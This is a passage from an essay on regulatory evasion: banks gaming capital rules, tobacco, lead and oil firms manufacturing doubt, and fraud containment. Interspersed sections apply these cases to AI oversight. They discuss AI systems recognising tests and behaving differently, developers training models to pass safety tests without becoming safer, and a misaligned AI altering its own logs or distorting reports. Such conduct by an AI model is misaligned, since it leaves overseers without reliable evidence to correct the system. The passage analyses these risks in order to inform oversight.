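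They also used a threshold in the rules. A bank with five or more exceptions in a year faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge, so a bank with four has a strong reason to be careful, while one already over the threshold has less to lose from another exception. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just below it. A bank with five exceptions may have a slightly worse model than one with four, but that alone would hardly explain such a large difference.

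The penalty was weak because a bank that understated its risk could end up with the same capital requirement as an honest bank, only later. The capital charge is a multiple of value at risk over ten days, starting at 3 and rising to a maximum of 4 for a bank with ten or more exceptions in a year. An honest bank with a true value at risk of $100 million needs $300 million of capital. A bank with the same risk that reports $75 million needs only $225 million at first. If its losses follow a bell curve, it should have about ten exceptions a year, which raises its multiple to 4 and its charge to $300 million. Closer supervision adds some burden, but a bank that is short of capital today may gladly accept it.

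Regulators still use this test. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports that JP Morgan had to hold billions of dollars more capital after the market turmoil of spring 2025, when the largest American banks had their most exceptions since 2021. An exception in such a quarter may reflect bad luck or an honest mistake. The penalty is the same whatever the cause, because regulators cannot infer a bank's motives from its losses.

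Requiring banks to hold more capital can make their under-reporting of risk worse. *Rational blinders*, a theoretical paper on regulation through banks' own models, argues that tighter requirements increase the reward for using an optimistic model. If regulators do nothing else, more banks may adopt such models, and the banks' risks may rise.

### Leverage ratios and output floors

After the crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets these international standards, added two protections against low risk weights. The first was a *leverage ratio*, which requires a bank to have capital worth at least 3 per cent of its total exposures, including many off its balance sheet. A bank now needs $3 of capital for the $100 asset that once required $1.60, however safe the asset appears.

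The second protection, agreed in 2017, was an *output floor*. A bank's own models may not reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard rules would give. If the standard figure is $100 and the bank's model gives $50, the bank must use $72.50, which raises an 8 per cent capital requirement from $4 to $5.80. The bank can still lower its requirement with an optimistic model, but by no more than 27.5 per cent of the standard figure.

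Governments have been slow to put all this into force. The leverage ratio now applies in the main banking centres, though American regulators decided in 2025 to relax an extra version of it for the largest banks from April 2026. The European Union introduced the output floor at 50 per cent in 2025 and plans to raise it to 55 per cent in 2026 and the full 72.5 per cent in 2030, with some concessions lasting longer. Britain plans to introduce its version in January 2027. Since 2010, American law has required large banks to satisfy the standard calculation as well as the one based on their models. In much of the world, the floor will not fully apply until more than twenty years after the conduits collapsed.

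Some banks soon found a way around the leverage ratio as well. They reduced their short-term lending just before reporting dates and increased it afterwards. The Basel Committee warned against this in 2018 and a year later told large banks to disclose averages over the quarter. This is Kane's cycle again, but the avoidance was much easier to correct than the conduits had been.

Acharya and colleagues cite research in which the leverage ratio predicted how bank shares performed in the crisis better than risk-weighted ratios did. They suggest that the leverage ratio was informative because banks were not managing it to satisfy regulators. Now that more banks have to meet a leverage requirement, the ratio's pre-crisis record may overstate how well it will work. The ratio also treats safe and risky assets alike, so a bank constrained mainly by it has a reason to swap safe assets for risky ones.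 Regulators therefore use it alongside risk weights, so that a bank that games one measure may still fail the other.

### How badly the rules failed

Banks changed the form of a guarantee, then the ownership of a tiny expected loss, then the assumptions in a risk model, and regulators were usually years behind. But the regulators were not dealing with criminals, as they are in money laundering. Most of the banks' methods were legal, and regulators themselves approved the crucial exemption in 2004, so this history is not simply one long defeat for them.

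But most banking stayed within the rules. Acharya and colleagues list the ten largest bank sponsors of conduits at the start of 2007. These banks' conduits had issued about $474 billion of paper, equal to only 3 per cent of the banks' $15 trillion in total assets but 84 per cent of their core capital. A rule can work for nearly everything a bank does and still fail if the remaining few per cent can wipe out its capital.

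The weaker rules relied on a label that the bank could choose or a number that it could calculate. Conduits did not appear where regulators required the same capital for the same risk, and they stopped growing when banks expected the United States to adopt that approach. Credit guarantees, which carried the full capital requirement, were never popular with commercial banks. Behn, Haselmann and Vig conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would work better. The evidence from conduits supports this only in part, because the American leverage test was very simple and banks still got round it through the accounting definition of an asset. Simplicity seems to matter less than how hard it is to change the measure without changing the risk.

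This kind of resistance is less worrying than that of an opponent determined to do harm whatever it takes. Banks wanted profit, and they stopped using a way around a rule when it no longer saved them money. Hijackers who switched to kidnapping after airports installed metal detectors were harder to deter because they wanted the attack itself.

### Estimating the effect of an AI safety rule

The Lucas critique applies to forecasts of an AI safety rule's effects that are based on past data. Suppose that existing AI systems with low scores on a safety test have caused 60 per cent of serious incidents. A regulator proposes to ban low-scoring systems, and an analyst forecasts 60 per cent fewer incidents. But developers produced those scores when little depended on them. If they respond to the rule by training half of the low-scoring systems to pass the test without making them safer, incidents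 may fall by only 30 per cent.

A rule based on the amount of computing power used in training has a similar weakness. Computing power may be a good guide to what a system can do as long as developers have no reason to use less of it. Once crossing a threshold brings expensive duties, a developer can look for ways to reach the same capability with just less computing power than the threshold. Data from before the rule would then overstate how many dangerous systems it covers.

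The forecast could also be too pessimistic. Developers who expected strict rules might improve their systems before the rules arrived, or go further than the rules required, just as companies might hurry to use a temporary tax credit. Past data cannot settle whether developers will mainly improve their systems or only their scores, but comparing the costs helps. Where improving the score is much cheaper than improving the system, the forecast is probably too optimistic.

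A government could get better estimates by phasing in an AI rule. Germany approved banks' risk models gradually, which let researchers compare similar loans under different rules at the same time. A government could also learn from countries that adopt a similar rule first. Both kinds of comparison include developers' responses to an actual rule, which data from before the rule cannot. They still require a measure of harm that developers do not control. Researchers caught banks under-reporting risk because borrowers eventually defaulted and trades lost money, whatever the banks' models had predicted. For AI systems whose worst failures are rare or hidden, such evidence may be scarce or arrive too late.

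AI adds a second possible source of error. The mortgages in a conduit did not respond to the capital rules, so economists only had to predict what bankers would do. An AI system that could recognise a new test might change its behaviour, even if its developer was trying to comply honestly. Data from before the rule would then leave out the system's response as well as the developer's.

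## How the tobacco, lead and oil industries delayed regulation

Banks could often satisfy a capital rule by rearranging their business. Companies that sold cigarettes, leaded petrol or oil had less room to do this, because the harm came from the product itself. Many of them instead tried to influence the people who might regulate them by paying scientists, disputing evidence, lobbying officials and fighting in court. Smoke, lead and carbon dioxide do not react to regulation, so these harms are passive, although the companies defending the products acted strategically.

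The three industries concentrated on delaying the early steps of the correction loop. Governments rarely ban a product when they are unsure whether it causes harm, so a company that keeps the cause in dispute may never have to fight a ban.

### Tobacco companies as sponsors of science

By late 1953, the evidence against cigarettes was strong. British and American studies had found in 1950 that lung-cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily, and American researchers had just shown that cigarette tar caused skin tumours in mice. On 14 December, the heads of almost every major American cigarette company met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. The next day they met the public-relations firm Hill & Knowlton, according to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*.

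Hill & Knowlton's founder, John Hill, advised the tobacco companies to become major sponsors of medical research. The historian Allan Brandt, quoted in PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*, considers this clever because paying for new studies implied that the existing ones were inadequate and made the companies look like participants in science rather than its opponents. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012) argues that the plan depended on giving academic scientists a financial tie to the industry.

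In January 1954, the tobacco companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", and announced a joint body that became the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The sugar industry had set up a similar foundation in 1943. Its first scientific director, Robert Hockett, moved to the tobacco committee in 1954, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes.

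The companies could fund a great deal of sound research and still avoid the question that mattered most to their customers, whether their products were harmful, so they did not need to fake results. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) analysed publications that the industry had funded or taken part in. Most were in chemistry, toxicology, pharmacology and agricultural science, and far fewer were about health.

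*Manufactured doubt* is uncertainty that a company creates or exaggerates to delay a correction. An executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson described this strategy in 1969, writing that "doubt is our product" because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind and to establish a controversy.

### Why doubt is cheap

Suppose a product is harmful and a typical small study has a 70 per cent chance of detecting the harm. Of 20 honest studies, about 14 will detect it and six will miss it. A company can publicise the six and call for more research, and 80 more studies will produce about 24 more negative results. Anyone who pools all the studies will still get the right answer, because a harmless product would almost never produce so many positive results by chance, but most people hear about only a few of the studies.

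The company can also profit from delaying regulation without winning the argument. If regulation would cost it $1 billion a year in profit and a campaign costs $20 million a year, the campaign pays for itself if it delays regulation by about a week for each year it runs. Public-health advocates gain nothing comparable from a week's progress, and usually have much less money.

Delay is hard to measure because nobody knows when regulators would otherwise have issued a rule. One of the few specific estimates comes from Landman and Glantz (2009), who report that Philip Morris's strategy delayed the EPA's risk assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992. A related technical compendium never came out. The company called its strategy "sand in the gears", and a sympathetic congressman, Thomas Bliley, helped to carry it out.

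Companies also offered to cooperate. In the late 1960s, the US National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies onto the committee planning a less hazardous cigarette, partly because they had expertise it lacked. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document for a large British company shows that the industry knew voluntary agreements did not work. Companies promoted them anyway because the agreements kept compulsory rules away and gave the companies access to ministers.

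Cigarettes were not entirely passive either, since manufacturers could redesign them. Tiny holes in the filters of "light" cigarettes let in air when a machine smoked them, so the official tar readings were low. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or took deeper puffs to get the nicotine they wanted, so they inhaled much more tar than the machine measured.

### United States v. Philip Morris

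The federal government sued the main cigarette companies in September 1999 under a law that Congress wrote for organised crime. After a nine-month trial that opened five years later, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that for more than fifty years the companies had "lied, misrepresented and deceived the American public" about the health effects of smoking, as PBS's *Judge Finds Big Tobacco Guilty of Racketeering Conspiracy* reports. She also found that they had controlled nicotine levels to create and sustain addiction, and publicly denied it.

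The Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* records that eleven senior people at Philip Morris broke an order to preserve documents during the lawsuit. The court barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, a trivial amount for a business of that size. In a passage quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, Kessler's opinion also condemned the industry's lawyers for carrying out policies of destroying documents, hiding the industry's links with paid witnesses and making baseless claims of legal privilege.

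The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar", and required the companies to keep their internal documents online until 2016. It also forbade them to revive the industry research bodies that a 1998 settlement with the states had dissolved, but the companies could still lobby. Kessler could not make them hand over past profits, because an appeals court had already ruled that out. Philip Morris called the ruling "not supported by the law or the evidence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

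The order also required each company to publish statements correcting what it had told the public. Television advertisements were due to begin by February 2007. An appeals court suspended the judgment in October 2006, then upheld most of it in 2009. The companies then disputed the wording of the statements for years and got the phrase "Here is the truth" removed. The advertisements appeared in November 2017, eighteen years after the government filed its case and more than a decade after it won.

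### How far smoking fell

During the first decade of the tobacco companies' campaign, cigarette consumption in the United States rose from about 3,500 per adult in 1954 to about 4,300 in 1963. In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the government's chief public-health spokesman, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 25 per cent by 1995 and 11 per cent by 2023.

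The correction came too late for many smokers. The U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) estimates that smoking caused more than 20 million early American deaths in the fifty years after the 1964 report. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) reports that tobacco still causes over 8 million deaths a year worldwide.

People often credit leaked documents with defeating the tobacco industry. A paralegal copied thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson's files, and researchers published the first studies of them in 1995. Lawsuits then forced the release of millions more. *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* describes how these documents damaged the industry's credibility and helped lead to a global treaty on tobacco control.

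Smoking in the United States had been falling for thirty years by 1995, when most of the tobacco companies' internal files were still secret. Government reports, warnings on packets, a ban on broadcast advertising, taxes and indoor smoking bans had all helped reduce it. The files, once released, probably strengthened later measures and certainly helped in court, but people could begin to reduce the harm without first exposing the deception. Nicotine's addictiveness and the jobs and tax revenue that cigarettes provided also contributed to the delay.

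### Leaded petrol and the demand for proof

Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped petrol engines from knocking, and leaded petrol was on sale by 1923. Removing the lead took sixty years (Needleman, 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*).

In 1924, workers died in violent delirium after accidents at plants that made the lead additive for gasoline, as Kovarik (2005) recounts in *ETHYL*. Several cities and states banned leaded gasoline, and the additive's maker suspended sales. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General examined drivers and garage workers for several months. In January 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban, but it called for longer studies because chronic poisoning might take years to appear. Sales resumed, and the government left most of those studies to the industry. Executives also told the public that there was no alternative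 to lead, which Kovarik says was false.

This arrangement was based on a principle from Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's chief medical adviser, that regulators should act on hard evidence of harm and not on conjecture. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) traces the principle to 1925 and argues that it set a precedent for letting the industry regulate itself.

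Under Kehoe's rule, how long a harm lasts depends on how much research takes place and who controls it. If independent scientists have a 10 per cent chance each year of proving a harm, the average wait for a correction is ten years. If the industry dominates the research and the chance falls to 2 per cent, the average wait is fifty years. For about half a century, the industry paid for almost all the American research on leaded petrol, most of it in Kehoe's own laboratory. The rule still sounds reasonable, because governments could hardly ban every suspected chemical, and the evidence in 1925 was much better for factory workers than for the public.

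The challenge came from outside medicine, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth from lead in meteorites. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory, which let him see how much lead there was everywhere else. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he argued that ordinary Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as people naturally would.

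Kehoe had found lead in everyone he tested and concluded that the levels were natural. Patterson thought Kehoe had only shown that they were typical. He later illustrated this with outlines of three human bodies, described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead*, in which dots represented lead. The outline for prehistoric people had a single dot. The outlines for the average American and for a person at Kehoe's threshold for poisoning had so many dots that they looked almost the same shade of grey.

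Patterson then lost research contracts, including one with the Public Health Service. The National Research Council also left him off its 1971 panel on lead in the air, although he was by then among the world's leading experts on the subject.

The paediatrician Herbert Needleman studied lead exposure in children who had no obvious symptoms. He collected baby teeth, which preserve a record of past exposure, from schoolchildren near Boston and compared 58 children with high lead levels to 100 with low levels. In 1979 he reported that the high-lead group scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test, after allowing for differences between their families. Teachers who did not know the children's lead levels also rated those with more lead as more distractible.

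Critics could fairly object that poorer children tend to be exposed to more lead and that Needleman might not have accounted for every difference. In 1991, two psychologists who had worked as expert witnesses for lead companies went further and accused him of scientific misconduct. University and federal inquiries cleared him, though investigators criticised how he had described his methods. Later studies in several countries, including some that followed children from birth, supported his main finding.

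### How lead left petrol

The EPA issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973, and manufacturers of the additive sued. They lost narrowly in 1976. The appeals court held that the agency could act on a significant risk of harm without waiting for proof of actual harm, a standard close to the opposite of Kehoe's rule.

Efforts to reduce smog helped just as much to remove lead from petrol. Carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975 to cut smog, and lead ruins them, so new cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of what anyone thought about lead's effect on children. General Motors had helped found the company that sold the lead additive, but it had since sold its share and now had a reason to want lead out of fuel.

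National surveys of blood samples then showed that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, almost in step with the decline in the amount of lead refiners added to petrol. This evidence persuaded the EPA to cut the limit on lead in petrol by about 90 per cent in the mid-1980s. The average blood level fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–1980 to 2.8 in 1988–1991. A complete ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles followed in 1996.

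Elsewhere, leaded petrol lasted much longer. Innospec, the last big producer of the additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials so that Iraq would keep buying it. The company had also paid to make a rival additive fail a field test. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 97 years after the refinery deaths. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

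### What Exxon's scientists projected

Oil companies employed their own scientists, and Exxon's knew a great deal about global warming. To test how much they knew, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), compared the company's forecasts with later changes in the climate. They collected 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers from Exxon and, after its 1999 merger with Mobil, from ExxonMobil. Twelve of these documents, from 1977 to 2003, contained sixteen usable temperature projections, twelve of which came from models that the company's scientists had built or run themselves.

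They first compared the projected and observed warming per decade. But a forecaster might understand the climate well and still get the temperature wrong by misjudging how much fuel people would burn. They therefore also calculated how strongly each projection had temperature responding to a given push on the climate:

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the warming in degrees Celsius and ΔF is the change in *radiative forcing*, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts, so the result is the warming implied by a doubling. A rise from 340 to 410 parts per million adds about 1 watt, so a projection of 0.6°C of warming over that rise implies about 2.2°C for a doubling.

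A projection counted as accurate if it differed from the observations by no more than the statistical uncertainty. On warming over time, ten of the sixteen projections (63 per cent) were accurate. Some of the sixteen were high and low versions of the same forecast, and counting each graph or table once gave ten out of twelve (83 per cent). On the second measure, three-quarters were accurate by either count.

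Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a *skill score*. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and one no better than assuming no warming scores zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67 per cent, and those from its own models 72 to 75 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for eighteen academic and government projections from the same era. Exxon's earliest projection scored poorly because it forecast too much warming, but its sixteen projections averaged 0.20°C per decade, almost the same as the independent scientists' 0.19°C.

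### What Exxon's executives said

An Exxon memo from 1988 recommended that the company emphasise the uncertainty in the science. In 2000, its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, because the models were not good enough. Exxon's own 1982 projection had put the difference at 1.3°C.

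ExxonMobil's scientists were uncertain about how much the planet would warm, but they did not have the doubts its executives suggested. Their projections had an average uncertainty of about 21 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the academics' projections, and the range excluded zero warming. In reports from 1979 to 1985, they expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. The United Nations' climate panel announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence on the climate. In 2004, ExxonMobil was still saying that scientific uncertainty prevented an objective estimate of the human role.

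When the research came out in 2023, ExxonMobil said that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and it cited a New York judge who had praised its staff in a 2019 case. It has also said that its scientists published their research, which is partly true, since five of the twelve documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers. The strongest evidence against the company is therefore the contrast between its research and its public statements, rather than any secret discovery.

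Two of the three researchers disclosed that they had given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies, which is another reason for caution. The researchers also had hindsight, whereas an executive in 1982 could not know which forecasts would prove accurate. But neither point explains why the company told the public that useful forecasts were impossible while its own scientists were making them.

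The courts have not settled whether oil companies are liable for deception or climate damage. In 2019, New York's attorney general lost a case that accused ExxonMobil of misleading investors about the cost of future climate rules. Dozens of cities, counties and states have brought broader claims for deception or climate damage. The Supreme Court declined to stop Honolulu's case in January 2025, but in February 2026 it agreed to hear an appeal by oil companies against a similar case from Boulder, Colorado. The question is whether federal law blocks such claims. If the Court rules that it does, many of them could end before any jury considers what the companies knew.

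It is even harder to say how much delay the oil companies caused, because the world gets most of its energy from fossil fuels, and many governments that faced no lobbying from a company like Exxon also acted slowly. In this case, both the resistance and the harm continue, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached another record in 2025.

### What the corrections relied on

| | Cigarettes | Leaded petrol | Fossil fuels |
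|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Cancer studies, 1950 | Deaths of workers, 1924 | Briefing to Exxon's managers, 1977 |
| Evidence outside company control | Studies of smokers | Ice, teeth and blood | Temperature records |
| Substitute | None as appealing to most smokers | Unleaded petrol | Costly until the 2010s |
| Result | 11 per cent of American adults smoked in 2023, down from 42 per cent in 1965 | No legal sales for cars anywhere since 2021 | Record emissions in 2025 |

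These cases weaken the simplest objection to the argument from past adaptation, which is that societies have only dealt with passive harms. Societies have corrected harms even when well-funded, intelligent people resisted, and a believer in adaptation can reasonably count cigarettes and leaded petrol as examples.

However, the sample is biased. Historians know about these campaigns because the deceptions eventually failed. If a company kept the cause of a harm in dispute forever, its victims might never learn what had made them ill, and the company would not appear in the table.

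The successes also depended on help that an AI system might be able to remove, most importantly independent measurement. Patterson's ice samples and the baby teeth Needleman collected held a record of lead exposure that no lead company could edit. A misaligned AI system that damaged the physical world would also leave physical traces. But if it distorted reports, research or financial accounts, and people relied on AI systems to check them, investigators might have no evidence as independent as the ice and teeth. To preserve some independent evidence, they would have to keep older records out of the system's reach and have people repeat part of the work themselves.

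Developers investigating an AI system would have a great advantage over Judge Kessler, because they own its logs and internal workings and can read them without a subpoena or an argument about legal privilege. They can also run the same system again under different conditions, which nobody could do with a tobacco executive. But the companies left damning documents because they had to coordinate thousands of people in writing. A single AI system might not need to put its reasons into words that people could read, and a system with access to its own logs could alter them. There would also be no insider to leak the evidence, as the paralegal did, unless another AI system reported it.

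Courts have less power over an AI system than over a company. A judge can fine a company or bar its executives from testifying, and the threat works because people care about money and reputation. An AI system has no assets to lose, so courts can influence it only through its developer or whoever runs it. Litigation is also slow. The first corrective advertisements appeared eighteen years after the government sued the cigarette companies, and an AI developer might replace its main product many times in that period.

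Drivers gave up leaded petrol easily because unleaded petrol did the same job. Organisations could replace a misaligned system with an older model, a competitor's model or human workers, and this would be easier before they had forgotten how to work without it. But the replacement would have to be free of the same fault. If several developers had used similar training methods, a competitor's model might have the fault too, just as another brand of cigarette carries the same risks.

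### AI companies in the same role

None of these tactics requires a misaligned system. An AI company with a profitable but unsafe product would have the same reasons to fund favorable research, offer voluntary commitments in place of rules, and insist that critics prove their case first. It would also hold most of the relevant data, as Kehoe's laboratory did. People could correct such a company with familiar methods, such as whistleblower protections, rules against destroying records, and publicly funded researchers with access to the systems. These histories are a much better guide to dealing with such a company than to dealing with an AI system that resists correction on its own behalf.

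The comparison can also be unfair, because experts sincerely disagree about the risks of AI and an executive who expresses doubt may mean it. Several AI companies have publicly warned that their own technology could be dangerous, which no cigarette maker did in 1954. The best way to recognise manufactured doubt is to compare what a company says in public with what its researchers tell it in private, as Supran and colleagues did for Exxon. If a company keeps its research secret, outsiders may need a leak or a court order to do this.

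A company could also protect a misaligned system without intending to. Early signs of misalignment are likely to be ambiguous, and a developer that could lose billions from a recall would have a reason to favour innocent explanations. The system would then benefit from the developer's campaign to cast doubt on the evidence, without having done anything to start it.

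## Fraud, organised crime and money laundering as contained but unsolved problems

The long fight over leaded petrol for cars ended when the last country stopped selling it. Fraud and organised crime have no such end point, because new criminals can replace those who go to prison. Banks and police forces have been adapting to these criminals for decades and have at best achieved *containment*, which means holding a harm at a tolerated level through continuous effort.

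### Chip cards and the move to online fraud

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies the stripe can make a working duplicate. A chip uses a secret key to produce a new code for each payment, so a copied code can't be used for the next one. Britain introduced chip cards in the mid-2000s, and the United States followed about a decade later. But the chip doesn't protect payments made by typing the card number into a website.

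Payments experts could therefore predict what fraudsters would do. Cordray (2016), in *Why US Card Fraud Is Now Present and Accounted For*, expected American card fraud to move to online and telephone purchases, as it already had in other rich countries. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, measured the change using a Federal Reserve survey of card networks. Between 2015 and 2016, the share of in-person spending that used a chip rose from 3.2 to 26.4 per cent. In-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The overall fraud rate hardly changed, going from 13.55 cents per $100 spent in 2015 to 13.46 cents in 2016.

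Online shopping was growing anyway, so remote fraud would probably have risen without chip cards. The survey's totals and rates imply that remote spending grew by about 11 per cent, which would have added roughly $0.4 billion of fraud at the 2015 rate. The remaining increase of about $0.8 billion almost exactly matches the fall in in-person fraud. We would expect this if fraudsters had switched to remote fraud, although one year of data can't rule out other causes, such as a larger supply of stolen card numbers.

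Britain has a longer record. The figures below come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which UK Finance, the banks' trade association, compiles from its members' reports.

| British card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £36.9 million | £4.7 million |
| Remote purchases | £432.3 million | £423.5 million |
| All card fraud | £618.1 million | £594.9 million |
| Number of cases | 1.8 million | 3.8 million |
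| Loss per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |

Chips have almost eliminated losses from counterfeit cards, and criminals who still make them mostly use them in countries without chip technology. Remote fraud has been much harder to reduce. Banks now send customers one-time passcodes to confirm online payments, and criminals trick customers into revealing them. The passcodes still help, since the average loss in a remote case fell from £300 to £132, but the number of cases more than doubled. The loss per £100 fell by about a third over the nine years. The per-£100 figures for 2017 to 2019 do not fit the loss totals well, so the overall decline is more reliable than the change in any single year.

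The worldwide loss has also fallen slowly, from 6.81 cents per $100 in 2022 to 6.58 cents in 2023, according to Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide in 2023*, and to 6.43 cents in 2024, according to Mammoth Times' *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). The United States had 26 per cent of the world's card spending in 2024 but 42 per cent of the losses. It lost about 10 cents per $100, twice the average elsewhere.

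The decline is not steady everywhere. AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan – Dec 2024* reports that the rate in Australia rose by 12 per cent in 2024 because of fraud at overseas online merchants. Criminals took $12.08 of every $1,000 spent at those merchants, about fifteen times the average for all Australian cards. That average fell from 77.6 cents per $1,000 in the year to June 2024 to 71.8 cents in the year to June 2025, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*.

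### From stolen cards to deceived customers

Better checks on who is making a payment have pushed some criminals towards persuading the real customer to make it. European rules require *strong customer authentication* for many electronic payments, which means at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from the customer's phone. According to The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments*, card fraud was 0.031 per cent of spending in the first half of 2023, and lower where customers had gone through these checks.

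The European Banking Authority (2025) and the European Central Bank concluded that strong authentication still worked against the types of fraud it was designed to stop. But total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, partly because more criminals were manipulating people into sending money themselves. Card fraud grew by 4 per cent and bank transfer fraud by 24 per cent, according to Mondaq's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*. Fraud still made up only about 0.002 per cent of the value of payments.

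Something similar then happened within transfer fraud in Britain. A criminal might pose as a house buyer's solicitor and send new account details for the deposit. Banks can catch some of these scams by checking whether the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay. Scams that redirect a genuine payment made up more than half of transfer-fraud losses in 2020 but less than a quarter in 2025. Losses from fake investments, fake sellers, false romances and advance fees rose by 35 per cent in 2025, to £437 million. A name check is little use against these scams because the victim intends to pay the account holder. Some of the rise may reflect frauds from earlier years, since people can take a long time to realise that an investment or a romance was fake.

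The new scams have not cancelled all the gains from better security. British losses from card, banking and transfer fraud rose by 6 per cent, from £1.20 billion in 2020 to £1.28 billion in 2025, while prices rose much faster. UK Finance estimates that in 2025 banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal without the customer's authorisation. Criminals are still finding new methods after twenty years of chip cards, but they take a smaller share of card spending.

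### How money laundering works

Criminals with large amounts of cash also have to explain where it came from. *Money laundering* means disguising the criminal origin of money, and textbooks usually divide it into three steps:

- *Placement* gets the money into the financial system. For example, a drug dealer might pay cash into a restaurant's account and record it as takings.
- *Layering* moves the money through several accounts, companies and countries, so that an investigator has to piece together records from each.
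- *Integration* brings the money back in a form that looks legitimate, such as a loan from a foreign company or the sale of a house.

A fraudster whose victims pay by bank transfer can skip placement, because the money is already in an account.

Governments try to interrupt this process by making private firms watch their customers. Banks must check who their customers are and who really owns a company, which makes layering harder. American banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, which makes placement riskier. Launderers responded by splitting large sums into deposits just below the limit, known as *smurfing*, and in 1986 Congress made the splitting itself a crime. Banks must also report suspicious-looking transactions of any size.

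Since the late 1980s, governments have extended these duties from bankers to accountants, lawyers, notaries, estate agents and car dealers (Levi 2020, *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*). In the 2023 fiscal year, American firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity.

### Whether the laws against laundering work

The best-known estimate of how much criminals launder comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. In *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), Pietschmann and Walker combined earlier studies and estimated that crime earned about $2.1 trillion in 2009, or 3.6 per cent of the world's economic output, and that about $1.6 trillion of this was available for laundering. They thought authorities seized or froze much less than 1 per cent of the laundered money, probably around 0.2 per cent,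 or about $3 billion.

Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of $3 trillion in criminal funds, or 0.1 per cent. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year complying with the rules, about a hundred times what authorities intercept. Pol concludes that the laws have almost no effect on criminal finances and that their basic design is probably at fault, although he accepts that the data are too poor for a definitive finding.

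The global totals are the weakest part of the calculation. Pietschmann and Walker say that their estimates need caution and that no method is good enough to serve as a standard. Levi calls such totals "facts by repetition" and finds no evidence that any authority uses them as a baseline to judge its policy. Estimates for smaller areas can differ. Europol, the European Union's police agency, calculated that European authorities confiscated about 1.1 per cent of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014, which is several times the UN's proportion but still very little.

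Another objection is that seizures are only one possible benefit of the laws. If criminals find it harder to spend their profits, some may commit fewer crimes, which the value of seized assets would not show. Pol's earlier *Uncomfortable truths* treated the share of money seized as an interim measure of effectiveness, for lack of a better one. On his 2020 figures, the laws would roughly pay for themselves if they prevented crimes that would have earned another $300 billion, a tenth of the $3 trillion total, assuming that each dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm. Pietschmann and Walker cite research in which drug abuse costs society twice as much as traffickers earn. If this were true of crime in general, preventing half as much crime would be enough. The low seizure rate alone does not prove that the laws fail, though nobody has shown that they prevent even this much.

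The dispute is harder to settle because governments disagree about what the laws are for. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, asked officials and prosecutors across the European Union, and their answers included less laundering, less crime in general, more confiscated assets, less tax evasion and compliance with international standards. Many governments count convictions, but IFC Review's *A Look at 20 Years of Anti-Money Laundering* points out that a high number could reflect either effective policing or widespread laundering. Levi adds that a country can impress international evaluators by charging more people with laundering the proceeds of their own crimes, whether or not crime falls.

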